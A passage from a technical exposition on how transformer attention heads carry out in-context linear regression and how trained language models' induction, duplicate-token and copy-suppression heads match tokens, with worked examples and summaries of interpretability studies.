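$$x_j \leftarrow x_j - \gamma \sum_i (x_i \cdot x_j)\, x_i.$$

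One head can do both jobs because they use the same inner products. The value matrix reads the data as well as the label, and the output matrix writes the data part back with the factor $-\gamma$. The query goes through the same transformation, so the labels remain a linear function of the data.

The transformation shrinks the directions in which the examples vary most. Each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $K$ becomes $\lambda(1 - \gamma\lambda)^2$. In the running example with $\gamma = 0.2$, the eigenvalues 2.62 and 0.38 become 0.59 and 0.33, so their ratio falls from 6.9 to 1.8. With the best step size, a gradient step is guaranteed to remove at least 25 percent of the error on the original data and at least 71 percent on the transformed data.

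Von Oswald and colleagues first tested a model that applies the same layer twice. Early in training, it resembled plain gradient descent, but by the end it was closer to GD++. After rescaling, its weights could again be averaged with the designed ones without harm. The learned $\gamma$ fell from 0.179 with 10 examples to 0.029 with 100, as expected, because the sum in the update grows with the number of examples.

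Von Oswald and colleagues also trained a five-layer model with separate weights for each layer. GD++ matched this model almost perfectly once it had its own $\eta$ and $\gamma$ for each layer, ten numbers in all. They chose these numbers to minimise the regression loss, not to imitate the transformer, so the fitting did not guarantee a match. The evidence from the weights is weaker here, because averaging the trained and designed matrices raised the loss for most random seeds. This may be because the scales of different layers can compensate for one another in ways that the simple rescaling does not undo.

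### Softmax heads on the same task

A single softmax head did clearly worse than one gradient step in von Oswald and colleagues' tests. A second head closed most of the gap. Layer normalisation also reduced accuracy, although models with it did better than gradient descent on inputs much larger than those in training.

He and colleagues examined the softmax case in more detail. They trained one layer with different numbers of heads on prompts of 40 examples in 5 dimensions, with label noise of variance 0.1. For any number of heads, the part of the query-key matrix that compares data was a multiple of the identity, $\omega I$, and the output-value matrix read only the label, with some factor $\mu$. The prediction of a model with $H$ heads was therefore

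$$\hat{y} = \sum_{h=1}^H \mu_h \sum_i \text{softmax}(\omega_h\, x_i \cdot x_q)_i\; y_i,$$

so $2H$ numbers describe the whole model. With two or more heads, these numbers followed a pattern:

- $\omega$ and $\mu$ had the same sign within each head, which makes a head either positive or negative.
- All the active heads had nearly the same size of $\omega$.
- The $\mu$ values of all the heads added up to about zero.

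One model with four heads had one positive head, two negative heads that shared the opposite role, and one head with weights near zero. All models with at least two heads made nearly the same predictions.

The pattern is what the algebra of opposite-sign heads requires. The average label cancels, and a gradient step on centred data remains, with learning rate $2\omega\mu$. The two-head model had $\omega \approx \pm 0.127$ and $\mu \approx \pm 3.50$, for a rate of 0.887. He and colleagues' theory gives the best rate as

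$$\eta^* = \frac{1}{1 + (1 + \sigma^2)\, d/N},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $d$ the dimension. In this experiment that is 0.879.

A single head cannot cancel the average label. It instead learned $\omega \approx 0.52$ and $\mu \approx 1.42$, which makes it a kernel smoother. With the trained values, an approximate formula derived by He and colleagues gives a loss of about 0.38 for one head and 0.22 for two. No method can get below the noise of 0.1.

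They also explain how training produces the pattern. When the weights are still small, part of the gradient pushes the $\mu$ of every head in the same direction until their sum is zero. Another part pushes each head's $\omega$ and $\mu$ towards the same sign. Later, higher-order terms become important and make $\omega$ equal in size across heads. In theory, the loss is lowest as $\omega$ approaches zero and $\mu$ grows to compensate, but the loss is nearly flat in that direction, so the value of $\omega$ at which training stops depends on the learning rate and the batch size.

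He and colleagues describe the result as nearly optimal up to a constant factor. The optimum is ridge regression with the best regularization strength, which solves the full system of equations. With the experiment's noise and number of examples, their bound on the factor is about 2.1, so the guarantee allows an error about twice the optimal one. Much of that gap arises because a single layer can't invert the Gram matrix.

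Softmax had a clear advantage on longer prompts. When He and colleagues tested the models on 10 to 100 examples, the errors of the softmax models kept falling as the prompt grew, while the error of a linear head began to rise beyond the 40 examples used in training. The linear head's weights contain the factor $1/N$ for $N = 40$, so at 100 examples its learning rate is effectively 2.5 times too large. Softmax avoids this problem because it automatically divides by the number of keys.

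The exponential matters little. He et al. replaced it with $1 + Cx$, $(1 + Cx)^2$ and $1 + \tanh(x)$, keeping the normalisation. The positive and negative heads appeared each time, and the effective learning rates were all between 0.88 and 1.01. Only the function's slope near zero seems to matter, because the trained scores are so small.

### Correlated inputs and several tasks

In the experiments so far, no input direction mattered more than any other, which favours an identity matrix in the query-key product. He and colleagues also trained two heads on correlated inputs. The query-key matrices became $\gamma\Omega$ and $-\gamma\Omega$, where $\gamma$ is now a small scale and $\Omega$ is positive definite but not diagonal. $\Omega$ was close to the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix, with an adjustment for the limited number of examples, though its exact form is a conjecture. The positive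 head's scores are therefore still a Gram matrix, but of data rescaled to even out the directions, and the negative head's scores are minus such a matrix.

O'Desky's theorem does not rule this out, because in these small models the head dimension equals that of the token column.

He and colleagues then gave each input two labels. The first depended on coordinates 1 to 4 and the second on coordinates 3 to 6. How the heads divided the work depended on how many there were:

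| Heads | What they learned |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | One kernel smoother for both labels, with extra weight on the shared coordinates 3 and 4 |
| 2 | One gradient step for both labels, also with extra weight on the shared coordinates |
| 3 | A separate gradient step for each label, with one head positive for the first label and negative for the second |
| 4 | A separate positive and negative head for each label, using only the coordinates that matter for it |

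The three-head solution varied from run to run. It shows that even in a model this small, one head can have two roles at once, so one label would not fully describe it.

### What the proofs say about training

Two groups proved in 2023 that the one-layer result is no accident. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, found the weights with the lowest possible loss for a single linear head. They assumed Gaussian inputs, labels without noise and true weights drawn equally from all directions. If the inputs have variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ along their principal axes, the best head multiplies axis $i$ by

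$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples. This is preconditioned gradient descent, in which each direction has its own step size. With many examples, the step sizes approach $1/\lambda_i$ and even out the directions completely. With few, the second term makes the correction more cautious. For variances of 4 and 1, the second axis gets a step four times as large in the limit, but only about three times as large with ten examples. When all the variances are equal, the formula reduces to the designed head with a particular learning rate.

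Ahn and colleagues proved where the minimum is, but not that training reaches it. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) proved in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* that gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, converges to a global optimum for one linear attention layer. These results make the one-layer experiments less surprising. A linear head that trains successfully on this task has to end up close to the designed one, because no linear head does better.

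Zhang and colleagues also proved that the trained head fails when the inputs in the prompt come from a different distribution than in training, but still works when only the query changes. If the query doubles in length, the inner products double, so the prediction doubles along with the correct answer. But if all the inputs double, including the query, the labels double and the inner products quadruple, so the prediction grows by a factor of eight while the correct answer only doubles. Exact least squares would adapt because it inverts the Gram matrix of each prompt, whereas the single head applies one average correction stored in its weights. Training on prompts with many different input distributions did not solve the problem for one linear layer, although larger nonlinear transformers were more robust in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

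The proofs for deeper models are weaker because they concern critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero. The loss can have several such points, and they need not be minima. Ahn and colleagues showed that when linear layers may update only the labels, weights proportional to the inverse covariance come arbitrarily close to a critical point. When the layers may also transform the data, the corresponding weights carry out GD++ if the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variances.

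Experiments by Ahn and colleagues suggest that training does reach these weights. Three-layer models in five dimensions reduced the loss almost to zero, and their matrices approached the predicted form in runs with five different covariances. However, Ahn and colleagues had fixed many entries in advance, such as those that would let labels affect the scores. Training only had to set the remaining entries, and the model could only implement algorithms of this general kind. Von Oswald and colleagues did not impose that structure, so their results are a better test of whether training produces it.

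For ReLU attention with uncorrelated inputs, Ahn and colleagues found an optimum of the same form as in the one-layer theorem for linear attention, provided that the labels do not affect the scores. With many examples, its scale is about twice as large, which makes up for the half of the scores that the ReLU sets to zero.

### Gradient descent or Newton's method

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that trained transformers follow a faster algorithm. Newton's method for inverting a matrix starts with a rough inverse $Z$ and repeats

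$$Z \leftarrow Z(2I - KZ).$$

Each Newton iteration squares the error matrix $I - KZ$. Starting from $Z = sI$, $k$ iterations give the same result as $2^k$ gradient steps. In the running example, one, two, three and four iterations therefore give 2, 2.125, 2.063 and 2.011, the predictions listed above for 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers.

Fu and colleagues compared predictions read from successive transformer layers with successive iterations of Newton's method and gradient descent. Each middle layer made about as much progress as three iterations of Newton's method, while gradient descent needed exponentially more steps to match the layers. The transformers also learned to handle data whose eigenvalues differ greatly, on which gradient descent performs poorly.

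Designed weights exist for this algorithm too. Fu and colleagues prove that a transformer can carry out $k$ Newton iterations in $k$ layers plus a constant number of extra layers. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows that two layers of linear attention are enough for one iteration. With ReLU layers added, the construction also approximates a second-order method for logistic regression, which predicts which of two classes an input belongs to. But three iterations per layer is faster than either construction, so the trained layers must be doing something else, even if their predictions improve at a similar rate.

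GD++ complicates the choice because it also converges much faster than ordinary gradient descent. Each of its layers replaces $K$ with $K(I - \gamma K)^2$, which triples the highest power of $K$. After five layers, the residuals involve powers of $K$ up to the 121st, compared with the fifth after five gradient steps and the 32nd after five Newton iterations. High powers allow a better approximation to the inverse but do not guarantee one. Von Oswald and colleagues note that the data transformation resembles the first terms of a series for an inverse matrix. A trained model that converges much faster than plain gradient descent could therefore be using Newton's method, GD++ or another method with similar convergence, and a match in speed does not show which.

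### Separate tokens for inputs and labels

All the constructions above put an input and its label in the same token column. In ordinary text, a question and its answer occupy different tokens, so a language model would first have to bring them together. Hagiwara (2025), in *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning*, makes a broader version of this objection. A linear head multiplies three copies of its input, so a designer who wants the product of only two matrices may have to add an identity matrix to the prompt. Hagiwara adds bias matrices to the queries, keys and values, which let the layer output its input unchanged or multiply only two matrices. He then uses this extended layer to build gradient descent for ridge regression from a more natural input layout. The bias matrices make design easier, but they change the architecture, and the construction does not show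 what training would find in an ordinary one.

According to Von Oswald and colleagues, each input can be paired with its label by an extra attention layer, such as their layer described earlier, which copies each label to the token before it. They also trained a two-layer model on prompts in which inputs and labels alternate. Its final loss matched that of one gradient step, not two, as expected if the first layer does the pairing. Shortly before the loss dropped to that level, the first layer's output at each token became sensitive to the next token but stayed insensitive to the others.

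Von Oswald and colleagues call these findings preliminary. Training took about ten times as long as with ready-made pairs, and it succeeded only when the first layer used softmax. A causal mask also hides the next token, so in a language model the label's token would instead have to copy the input from the token before it. The second layer could use those pairs equally well, since it needs the input and label together, in either token.

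Text is also not obviously linear. Von Oswald and colleagues address nonlinearity by placing a feed-forward layer before the attention head, so that the head fits a linear model to learned features. They tested this on sine waves with random amplitude and phase, giving the model ten points from each. The trained transformer closely matched a network whose features had been trained for the purpose and whose output layer then took one gradient step. The task is still small, with a single number as input.

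### Doubts about pretrained language models

Even if every part of the construction can be learned, language models might not learn it. The regression models are trained only on prompts full of examples, whereas a language model is trained on general text and develops the ability to learn from examples in the process. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) objects that this difference makes the earlier experiments a poor guide to real models.

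Shen and colleagues compared learning from the prompt with gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. The two responded differently to the order of the examples and changed the model's output distribution in different ways. The differences between them on three performance measures varied with the dataset, the model and the number of examples. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

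The designed head adds up the examples, so it gives the same prediction in any order. In deeper models with a causal mask, order matters because the residual of an early example depends only on the examples before it. Sensitivity to order is therefore evidence against the simplest version of the construction, but not against every stacked version.

In von Oswald and colleagues' hypothesis, gradient descent acts on a small model that exists only in the activations and is fitted to features the network has computed. Gradient descent on the language model's own weights is a different process and could have different effects, even if some heads do take gradient steps internally. Testing whether they do requires examining individual heads. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their account to explain only a limited part of how transformers learn from context.

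## Heads in trained language models that match tokens by inner product

The best-understood heads that compare tokens in language models check whether one token matches another, which is a simpler job than regression. A duplicate-token head finds an earlier copy of the current token. An induction head finds the token that followed that earlier copy. A copy-suppression head finds an earlier copy of the word that the model is about to predict and makes that word less likely.

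These heads compare tokens by inner products, but their query-key matrices can be very different from the identity matrix used in the designed heads. The query and the key often read from different parts of the residual stream.

### How an induction head works

If a text has mentioned "Mount Etna" and has just reached "Mount" again, "Etna" is a good guess for the next word. Elhage and colleagues found heads that make this kind of prediction in a two-layer attention-only model. The computation needs two heads in different layers.

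1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and writes a copy of that token's content into a separate part of the column. The column of "Etna" now also contains "Mount".
2. In the later layer, the induction head compares the current token's content with these copies. The second "Mount" matches the copy stored at "Etna", so the head attends to "Etna".
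3. The induction head's output-value matrix copies "Etna" to the current position, which raises its probability as the next word.

In the notation of the designed heads, the previous-token head turns each column into $(x_i \mid z_i)$ with $z_i = x_{i-1}$. The induction head's query reads $x_i$ and its key reads $z_j$, so

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & I \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S_{ij} = x_i \cdot z_j = x_i \cdot x_{j-1}.$$

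Suppose four tokens have the contents (0, 2), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), so the fourth repeats the first. Each token stores a copy of the previous token's content, and the first stores (0, 0) because nothing precedes it. The stored copies are then (0, 0), (0, 2), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and their inner products with the fourth token's content give scores of 0, 4, 0 and 2. Softmax puts 85 percent of the weight on the second token, the one that followed the first (0, 2).

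This $M$ computes exact inner products of content, yet its diagonal is zero and it is not symmetric. Its symmetric part has as many eigenvalues of $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ as of $+\tfrac{1}{2}$. The balance of signs that O'Desky found in every trained head is therefore no evidence against matching, since an ideal induction head has it too. The identity appears only after multiplying $M$ by the previous-token head's output-value matrix $P$:

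$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ I & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad MP = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Elhage and colleagues examined this product in trained weights, writing it as a table of scores between vocabulary tokens. For induction heads, its eigenvalues were mostly positive, so tokens tend to match themselves. This is a weaker property than being an identity matrix, in which every token would match itself equally strongly and match no other token.

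Another approach measures whether one head writes where another reads. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, add up the squared cosines of the angles between two heads' subspaces. If the subspaces share some coordinate axes and are otherwise at right angles, the sum is the number of shared axes. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions would score about 5.3. In a two-layer model, outputs and keys overlapped strongly only between the two main previous-token heads and the strongest induction head. In GPT-2 small, the overlap was also high between previous-token heads and induction heads.

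This overlap does not depend on the induction head's query matrix, so a high value shows that the induction head reads what the previous-token head writes, but not that it compares this with the current token.

Behavioural tests check whether heads compare tokens. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, fed models random sequences followed by an exact repeat, and measured how much each head attended from a repeated token to the token after its first occurrence. They subtracted the attention to the same position when the second half was not a repeat, which removes any preference for a fixed distance. The models had been trained only on patterns generated by simple rules on a grid, with no text. They had 22 times as many heads above a threshold score as untrained models.

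The threshold was the 99th percentile of the untrained heads, so a 22-fold increase means roughly a fifth of the trained heads passed. Many of these may be weak. The test also covers only the matching step, so a head could pass it without copying anything.

### Duplicate tokens and suppressed copies

A duplicate-token head is closer to the designed heads, because it compares the same kind of content in the query and the key. Its $M$ should be near a positive multiple of the identity matrix on the subspace that holds token identity, and can be anything on the rest of the stream. In the four-token example, plain inner products give the fourth token the scores 4, 0, 2 and 4. It matches the first token and itself equally, so softmax gives each 46 percent of the attention. To attend only to the earlier copy, the head needs a position term or the strict mask described above.

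Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, compared the heads of GPT-2 small by splitting each attention score into 64 terms, one for each dimension of the head. Duplicate-token head 3.0 (layer 3, head 0, counting from zero) used many terms, as expected if it compares whole token identities. Previous-token head 4.11 mainly used one. A head that acts as an identity map on the token subspace would use many terms, but using many terms does not show that a head weights all those dimensions equally.

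The best-documented copy-suppression head is head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) analysed in *Copy Suppression*. Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier layers may predict "love" again just because it has already appeared. The head's query depends on this prediction and its key on the identity of each earlier token, so the head attends to "love". Its output-value matrix then writes roughly the negative of that token, which makes "love" less likely and "war" more likely.

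The head therefore compares a predicted token with an actual one. The two have different representations in the stream, so $M$ has to translate between them and need not resemble an identity matrix. McDougall and colleagues tested this matching across the vocabulary, using queries built from the directions that the model uses to predict tokens and keys built from the output of the first feed-forward layer for each token. For about 96 percent of tokens, the query for a token scored highest with the key for that same token. For about 85 percent, attending to a token put it among the ten tokens whose probability the head lowered most.

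Both tests concern rankings, so they do not show that the off-diagonal scores are small. In a third test, McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the head's effect copy suppression explains. They removed everything else the head did, and what remained reproduced 76.9 percent of its effect on the model's predictions for ordinary web text.

| Head | Query reads | Key reads | What should resemble an identity |
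| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duplicate-token | Current token | Token at the key's position | $M$ on the token subspace |
| Induction | Current token | Copy of the token before the key | $M$ times the previous-token head's output-value matrix |
| Copy-suppression | Predicted next token | Token at the key's position | $M$ between prediction and token directions |

### Query-key products near the identity

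A multiple of the identity does not depend on the arbitrary axes of the residual stream, unlike most patterns in the entries of $M$. Trockman and Kolter (2023), in *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, found traces of this pattern in vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. In a small model pretrained on ImageNet, the query-key products of many heads had a clearly positive diagonal, most visibly in the early layers, while the output-value products tended to have a negative diagonal. The same architecture trained only on CIFAR-10, a much smaller dataset, did not show such clear diagonals.

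In GPT-2 the pattern was weaker and often reversed, with negative diagonals in the query-key products and positive ones in the output-value products.

A matrix can have a visible diagonal without being close to the identity. Trockman and Kolter suggest that $W_Q$ and $W_K$ may be roughly the same random matrix. If that matrix has independent entries with variance $1/d_h$, the diagonal entries of $M$ are about 1 and the off-diagonal entries are typically about $1/\sqrt{d_h}$ in size. Their vision model had 192 dimensions and a head dimension of 64, so the off-diagonal entries would be about 0.125 in size, but their squares in each row would add up to about three times the square of the diagonal entry.

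Such a head would still compare tokens well. With $W_Q = W_K$, its scores form a Gram matrix of the projected data, whatever the off-diagonal entries are. For vectors nearly at right angles, the scores typically differ from the full inner product by $1/\sqrt{d_h}$ of the product of the vectors' lengths, or about an eighth for $d_h = 64$. The head can compute exact inner products in at most 64 dimensions, but it can approximate them in far more.

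What these heads compare may be mostly position. Suppose each column is the sum of random content $x_i$, with independent entries of variance 1, and a position vector $p_i$. With $M = \beta I$, the expected score is

$$\beta\, p_i \cdot p_j \quad (i \neq j), \qquad \beta\,(d + \|p_i\|^2) \quad (i = j).$$

Each token then attends mainly to itself and to tokens at nearby positions. This is useful in images, where neighbouring patches are related, but it is not a search for matching content. Conversely, a head can make tokens attend to their own positions without an $M$ near the identity. Yamagiwa and colleagues found this attention pattern in head 4.7 of GPT-2 small, and a position term alone could produce it.

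Trockman and Kolter tested whether the pattern was useful by initializing new models with $M$ near a positive multiple of the identity and the output-value product near a negative one. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a small vision model rose from 86.1 to 90.8 percent. On ImageNet, the gain was 2.8 to 4.1 points with one training recipe and about half a point with a longer one. In an ablation, the query-key pattern alone gave 1.8 points of the 4.0-point total gain.

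The gains in language were small. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) fell from 28.87 to 28.21. Lee and colleagues repeated the test in a language model with 400 million parameters and found almost no difference, 17.81 against 17.83. Perplexity varied by about as much between seeds of their 1.6-billion-parameter model. Training first on the grid patterns lowered the 400-million-parameter model's perplexity to 16.32. When they reset parts of such a model before training it on text, resetting the attention weights reduced the benefit most. Attention weights can therefore carry useful structure into language training, but a near-identity $M$ accounts for little of that structure.

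### Symmetric and directional parts

Any $M$ splits into a symmetric part $(M + M^T)/2$, which scores a pair the same in both directions, and an antisymmetric part $(M - M^T)/2$, whose score changes sign when query and key swap. To see what each part compares, write $W = (W_Q + W_K)/2$ for the average of the two weight matrices and $E = (W_Q - W_K)/2$ for half their difference. Then

$$S_{ij} = (W h_i)\cdot(W h_j) - (E h_i)\cdot(E h_j) + \big[(E h_i)\cdot(W h_j) - (W h_i)\cdot(E h_j)\big].$$

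The first term is an inner product of projected data, and the second is the negative of another, which produces the negative eigenvalues that O'Desky found. The bracket is the directional part. If training makes $W_Q$ and $W_K$ nearly equal, $E$ is small and the scores are close to a Gram matrix, although the negative eigenvalues never quite disappear.

How symmetric $M$ becomes depends on the training task. Saponati and colleagues found that models trained to fill in missing words using context from both sides, such as ModernBERT, have more symmetric query-key matrices than models trained to predict the next word, such as GPT and LLaMA 3. They attribute this to how training updates $M$. Each pair of tokens contributes a multiple of $h_i h_j^T$, and when either token can help predict the other, the pair also contributes $h_j h_i^T$. In left-to-right prediction, only earlier tokens help predict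 later ones, so the second term is missing.

Saponati and colleagues also found that in the left-to-right models, a few columns of $M$, which belong to the key side, were much larger than the rows. So some features affect a token's score as a key far more than its score as a query. Initializing bidirectional models with symmetric matrices improved their performance on language tasks.

These results explain why near-identity weights are hard to find in GPT-2, but they are weak evidence of how much matching the model does. The symmetric and antisymmetric parts of the ideal induction matrix are equal in size, as they are on average in a random matrix, so a measure of symmetry applied to $M$ alone would not detect the comparison.

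### Splitting a score into readable terms

Since the relevant subspaces are learned, researchers need a way to find them. One option is the singular value decomposition, which writes $M$ as a sum of simple pieces:

$$M = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^T, \qquad S_{ij} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (u_k \cdot h_i)(v_k \cdot h_j).$$

The $u_k$ on the query side are perpendicular unit vectors, as are the $v_k$ on the key side, and the singular value $\sigma_k$ is the weight of the pair $(u_k, v_k)$.

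The other option splits the token columns instead of $M$. If $h_i = \sum_f a_f f$ and $h_j = \sum_g b_g g$, where $f$ and $g$ are directions with known meanings, then

$$S_{ij} = \sum_{f,g} a_f\, b_g\, (f^T M g).$$

Anthropic's *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025) uses this formula with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe each column with a few directions from a large dictionary. The split is exact only if the products include the part of each column that the dictionary misses. It can also have many terms, since 50 active features on each side give 2,500 products.

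As an invented example, suppose a head has to find a name. The query's two coordinates mean "a name belongs here" and "John has appeared twice", and both are 1. The key's coordinates mean "Mary" and "John". Let

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values are about 2.83 and 1.41. The key-side singular vectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), each divided by $\sqrt{2}$. The first represents "either name" and the second represents "Mary rather than John". The third key in the table is a word like "they", which represents both names.

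| Key | Name needed × Mary | Name needed × John | Repeat × Mary | Repeat × John | Singular terms | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mary | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 + 1 | 3 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 2 − 1 | 1 |
| They | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 4 + 0 | 4 |

Both splits are correct, but one writes the score of "they" as four feature products and the other as a single nonzero singular term. The larger singular term adds 2 to the scores of both names, so it cancels in the softmax between them. The preference for Mary therefore comes entirely from the smaller term. If the two names are the only keys, Mary gets 88 percent of the attention and the other name gets 12 percent.

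The singular split is also not unique for heads like the designed ones. If $M$ is the identity, all the singular values are equal, and any set of perpendicular axes can serve as the singular vectors. The inner product of (1, 0) and (0, 2) is 0 + 0 along the usual axes but 1 − 1 along axes turned by 45 degrees, so the individual terms have no meaning for such a head. Feature products depend on the dictionary but not on a choice of axes.

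### What the splits recover on the indirect-object task

Researchers have tested these methods mostly on one task. A model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2023) traced how GPT-2 small does this. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) carry this information to the last word. Name-mover heads at that word then attend to the name that was not repeated and copy it.

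Franco and Crovella tried to recover this circuit from the singular terms, using 256 prompts. Whenever a head gave a pair of tokens an attention weight above one half, they discarded the largest set of terms whose sum was zero or less. This usually left 20 terms or fewer, and often two or three. They then looked for the earlier heads that had written along the directions of the remaining terms, and repeated the process from those heads.

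The small number of terms is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rule tends to produce short lists. Given 64 independent, normally distributed terms whose sum is one standard deviation above zero, it would typically keep only four or five. Consistency across prompts is better evidence. S-inhibition head 8.6 used about the same six terms each time it attended strongly. Removing the corresponding signals usually made GPT-2 worse at the task, while strengthening them made it better. These edits were tiny compared with the whole column, and the cosine similarity between the edited and original columns was above 0.999 in most cases.

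When Franco and Crovella kept only the most frequent connections, 52 percent of the heads in their trace were also in Wang and colleagues' circuit, and the trace included 69 percent of the heads in that circuit. Some of the other 48 percent of heads in the trace may be real additions to the circuit. One candidate is head 2.8, which attends to the verb and passes information to a previous-token head and an S-inhibition head. But without a complete account of the circuit to compare with, it is hard to tell real additions from errors.

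In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) fix the problem of terms that cancel in the softmax. They treat each combination of an earlier component and a singular direction as a candidate signal, and estimate its effect on the attention weight itself. They then remove the most important signals one by one until the attention falls below a threshold. For rotary models, they apply the position-dependent rotations to the token columns, so each head keeps a single query-key matrix.

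On the indirect-object task, the resulting circuits averaged 154 connections in GPT-2 small, down from 639 with the group's previous method, and 215 in Gemma-2 2B, down from 7,086. Most signals used one singular direction.

The signals also show what one name-mover head matches. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes the same feature at "to", and name-mover head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two match. When the indirect object comes first in the pair, this feature cannot identify it, and head 9.9 uses more general cues about sentence structure. The head therefore compares roles in the sentence, and the signals for the two orders point in partly opposite directions.

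Franco and colleagues found that this variation depends on the model. GPT-2's circuits fell into two groups by the order of the names, while Pythia-160M's varied with the wording of the prompt. In a multilingual model, circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, so the same heads used partly different signals in English, French, Spanish and Portuguese.

The method leaves much unexplained. A language model wrote descriptions of the signals, and another judged whether each description fitted strongly activating text better than random text. By this test, 63 percent of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50 percent in Pythia-160M and 31 percent in Gemma-2 2B. Passing shows only that a description does better than chance. The traces also stop at feed-forward layers, so they do not show what caused a signal that such a layer writes.

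Analyzing the weights alone recovers less of the known circuit. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared subspaces and found a strong link from S-inhibition head 8.10 to name-mover head 9.6. But the known links from duplicate-token and induction heads to the keys of S-inhibition heads were not among the 30 strongest connections of each type. Two subspaces can overlap little as a whole even if one shared direction carries the important signal.

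A much smaller model can solve the task without comparing names. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny transformers on sequences of three names, such as John, Mary, John, followed by a marker. At the marker, the model had to name the person mentioned only once. A one-layer model with one head gave each name a probability of about 50 percent, while a one-layer model with two heads solved the task perfectly. Adhikari explains the solution partly by the eigenvalues of the query-key matrices, especially a large negative one of about −17.5 in the second head, which he reads as suppression.

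That explanation cannot be right as it stands. The answer depends only on what the marker's query attends to, and in a one-layer model the marker's column is the same in every prompt. The marker's score for a key is therefore a fixed number for the name plus a fixed number for the position, and most of $M$ never affects the answer. The information about which name occurs twice comes from the softmax, because a repeated name counts twice in the denominator and so changes the weights of all the names. So even a head trained on a matching task may solve it without taking an inner product between the items to be matched.

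### Where the trained heads depart from the designed ones

Trained heads read from learned subspaces instead of separate blocks of coordinates, and a head can use different parts of those subspaces for different prompts. Franco and Crovella found that a head used one consistent set of singular terms when it attended strongly and a completely different but also consistent set when it did not. A list of the largest singular values would not show which set matters for a given prompt.

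One head can also have several functions. Yamagiwa and colleagues note that head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, also scores highly as an induction head. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) looked for separate functions inside heads by learning a mask that scales each singular direction. They trained the mask to preserve the model's predictions while switching off as many directions as possible. They report that a small set of directions is enough on the indirect-object task, and that name-mover heads contain several overlapping functions. But every matrix, even a random one, has perpendicular singular directions, so two directions don't have separate functions just because they are perpendicular.

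The output-value matrices give some independent support. Elhelo and Geva tested which word relations, such as country to capital, each head's output-value matrix implements. They found that a single head tends to implement more relations in smaller models. For some relations, such as a word and its last letter, the weights predicted the head's output less well when the head could attend to the rest of the prompt, which suggests that the head's function changes with context.

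Conversely, one comparison can be spread over many heads. When designed heads split an inner product, each covers different coordinates, but in GPT-2 small, several heads write the same signal. Performance fell more when Franco and Crovella removed the outgoing signals of heads 0.9 and 0.11 together than when they removed either head's signals alone. Changing only what the receiving heads read had a smaller effect, which suggests that other paths carry the same information. An experiment that removes one matching head may therefore underestimate how much the model depends on matching.

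Unlike ReLU heads, softmax heads must attend to something even when nothing matches. Trained heads often give most of their weight to the first token of the text, whatever it is. This token resembles the dummy token in the softmax constructions, but its score is learned and can vary with the query, whereas the dummy token has a known score of zero. The first token's score therefore acts as a threshold that a match's score must exceed. Franco and Crovella leave out the cases in which heads attend to the first token, so their trace does not explain how a head detects that there is no match.

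## What makes a hand-designed circuit interpretable

Working out what a trained head compares takes elaborate methods, but nobody has to work out what the row-delivering head does, because its designer has written it down. Designed circuits in general have a reputation for being interpretable. But "interpretable" can refer to at least four properties, and a circuit can have some of them without the others:

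- Someone knows the algorithm and can state its steps.
- Every coordinate has a stated meaning, such as "first number of the data" or "code of the third token".
- The weights are readable, so a person without the design notes can work out the algorithm from them.
- Interventions have predictable effects, so changing one part changes the output as the description implies.

The row-delivering head has all four properties. In the running example, each token column has eight coordinates: two for data, three for the position code and three for the workspace. The query-key matrix $M$ has two nonzero entries out of 64 and the output-value matrix has three, and the locations of these entries show which coordinates the head reads and writes. Setting the fifth coordinate to zero in every column erases the third token's code. As expected, the second token then receives (1, 2, 0) instead of (1, 2, 2).

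### The same head after a rotation

Now choose a random 8-by-8 orthogonal matrix $Q$, which rotates (and perhaps reflects) vectors without changing lengths or angles. Replace every token column $h$ by $Qh$, and write $N$ for the output-value matrix $W_O W_V$. To match, the head's matrices become

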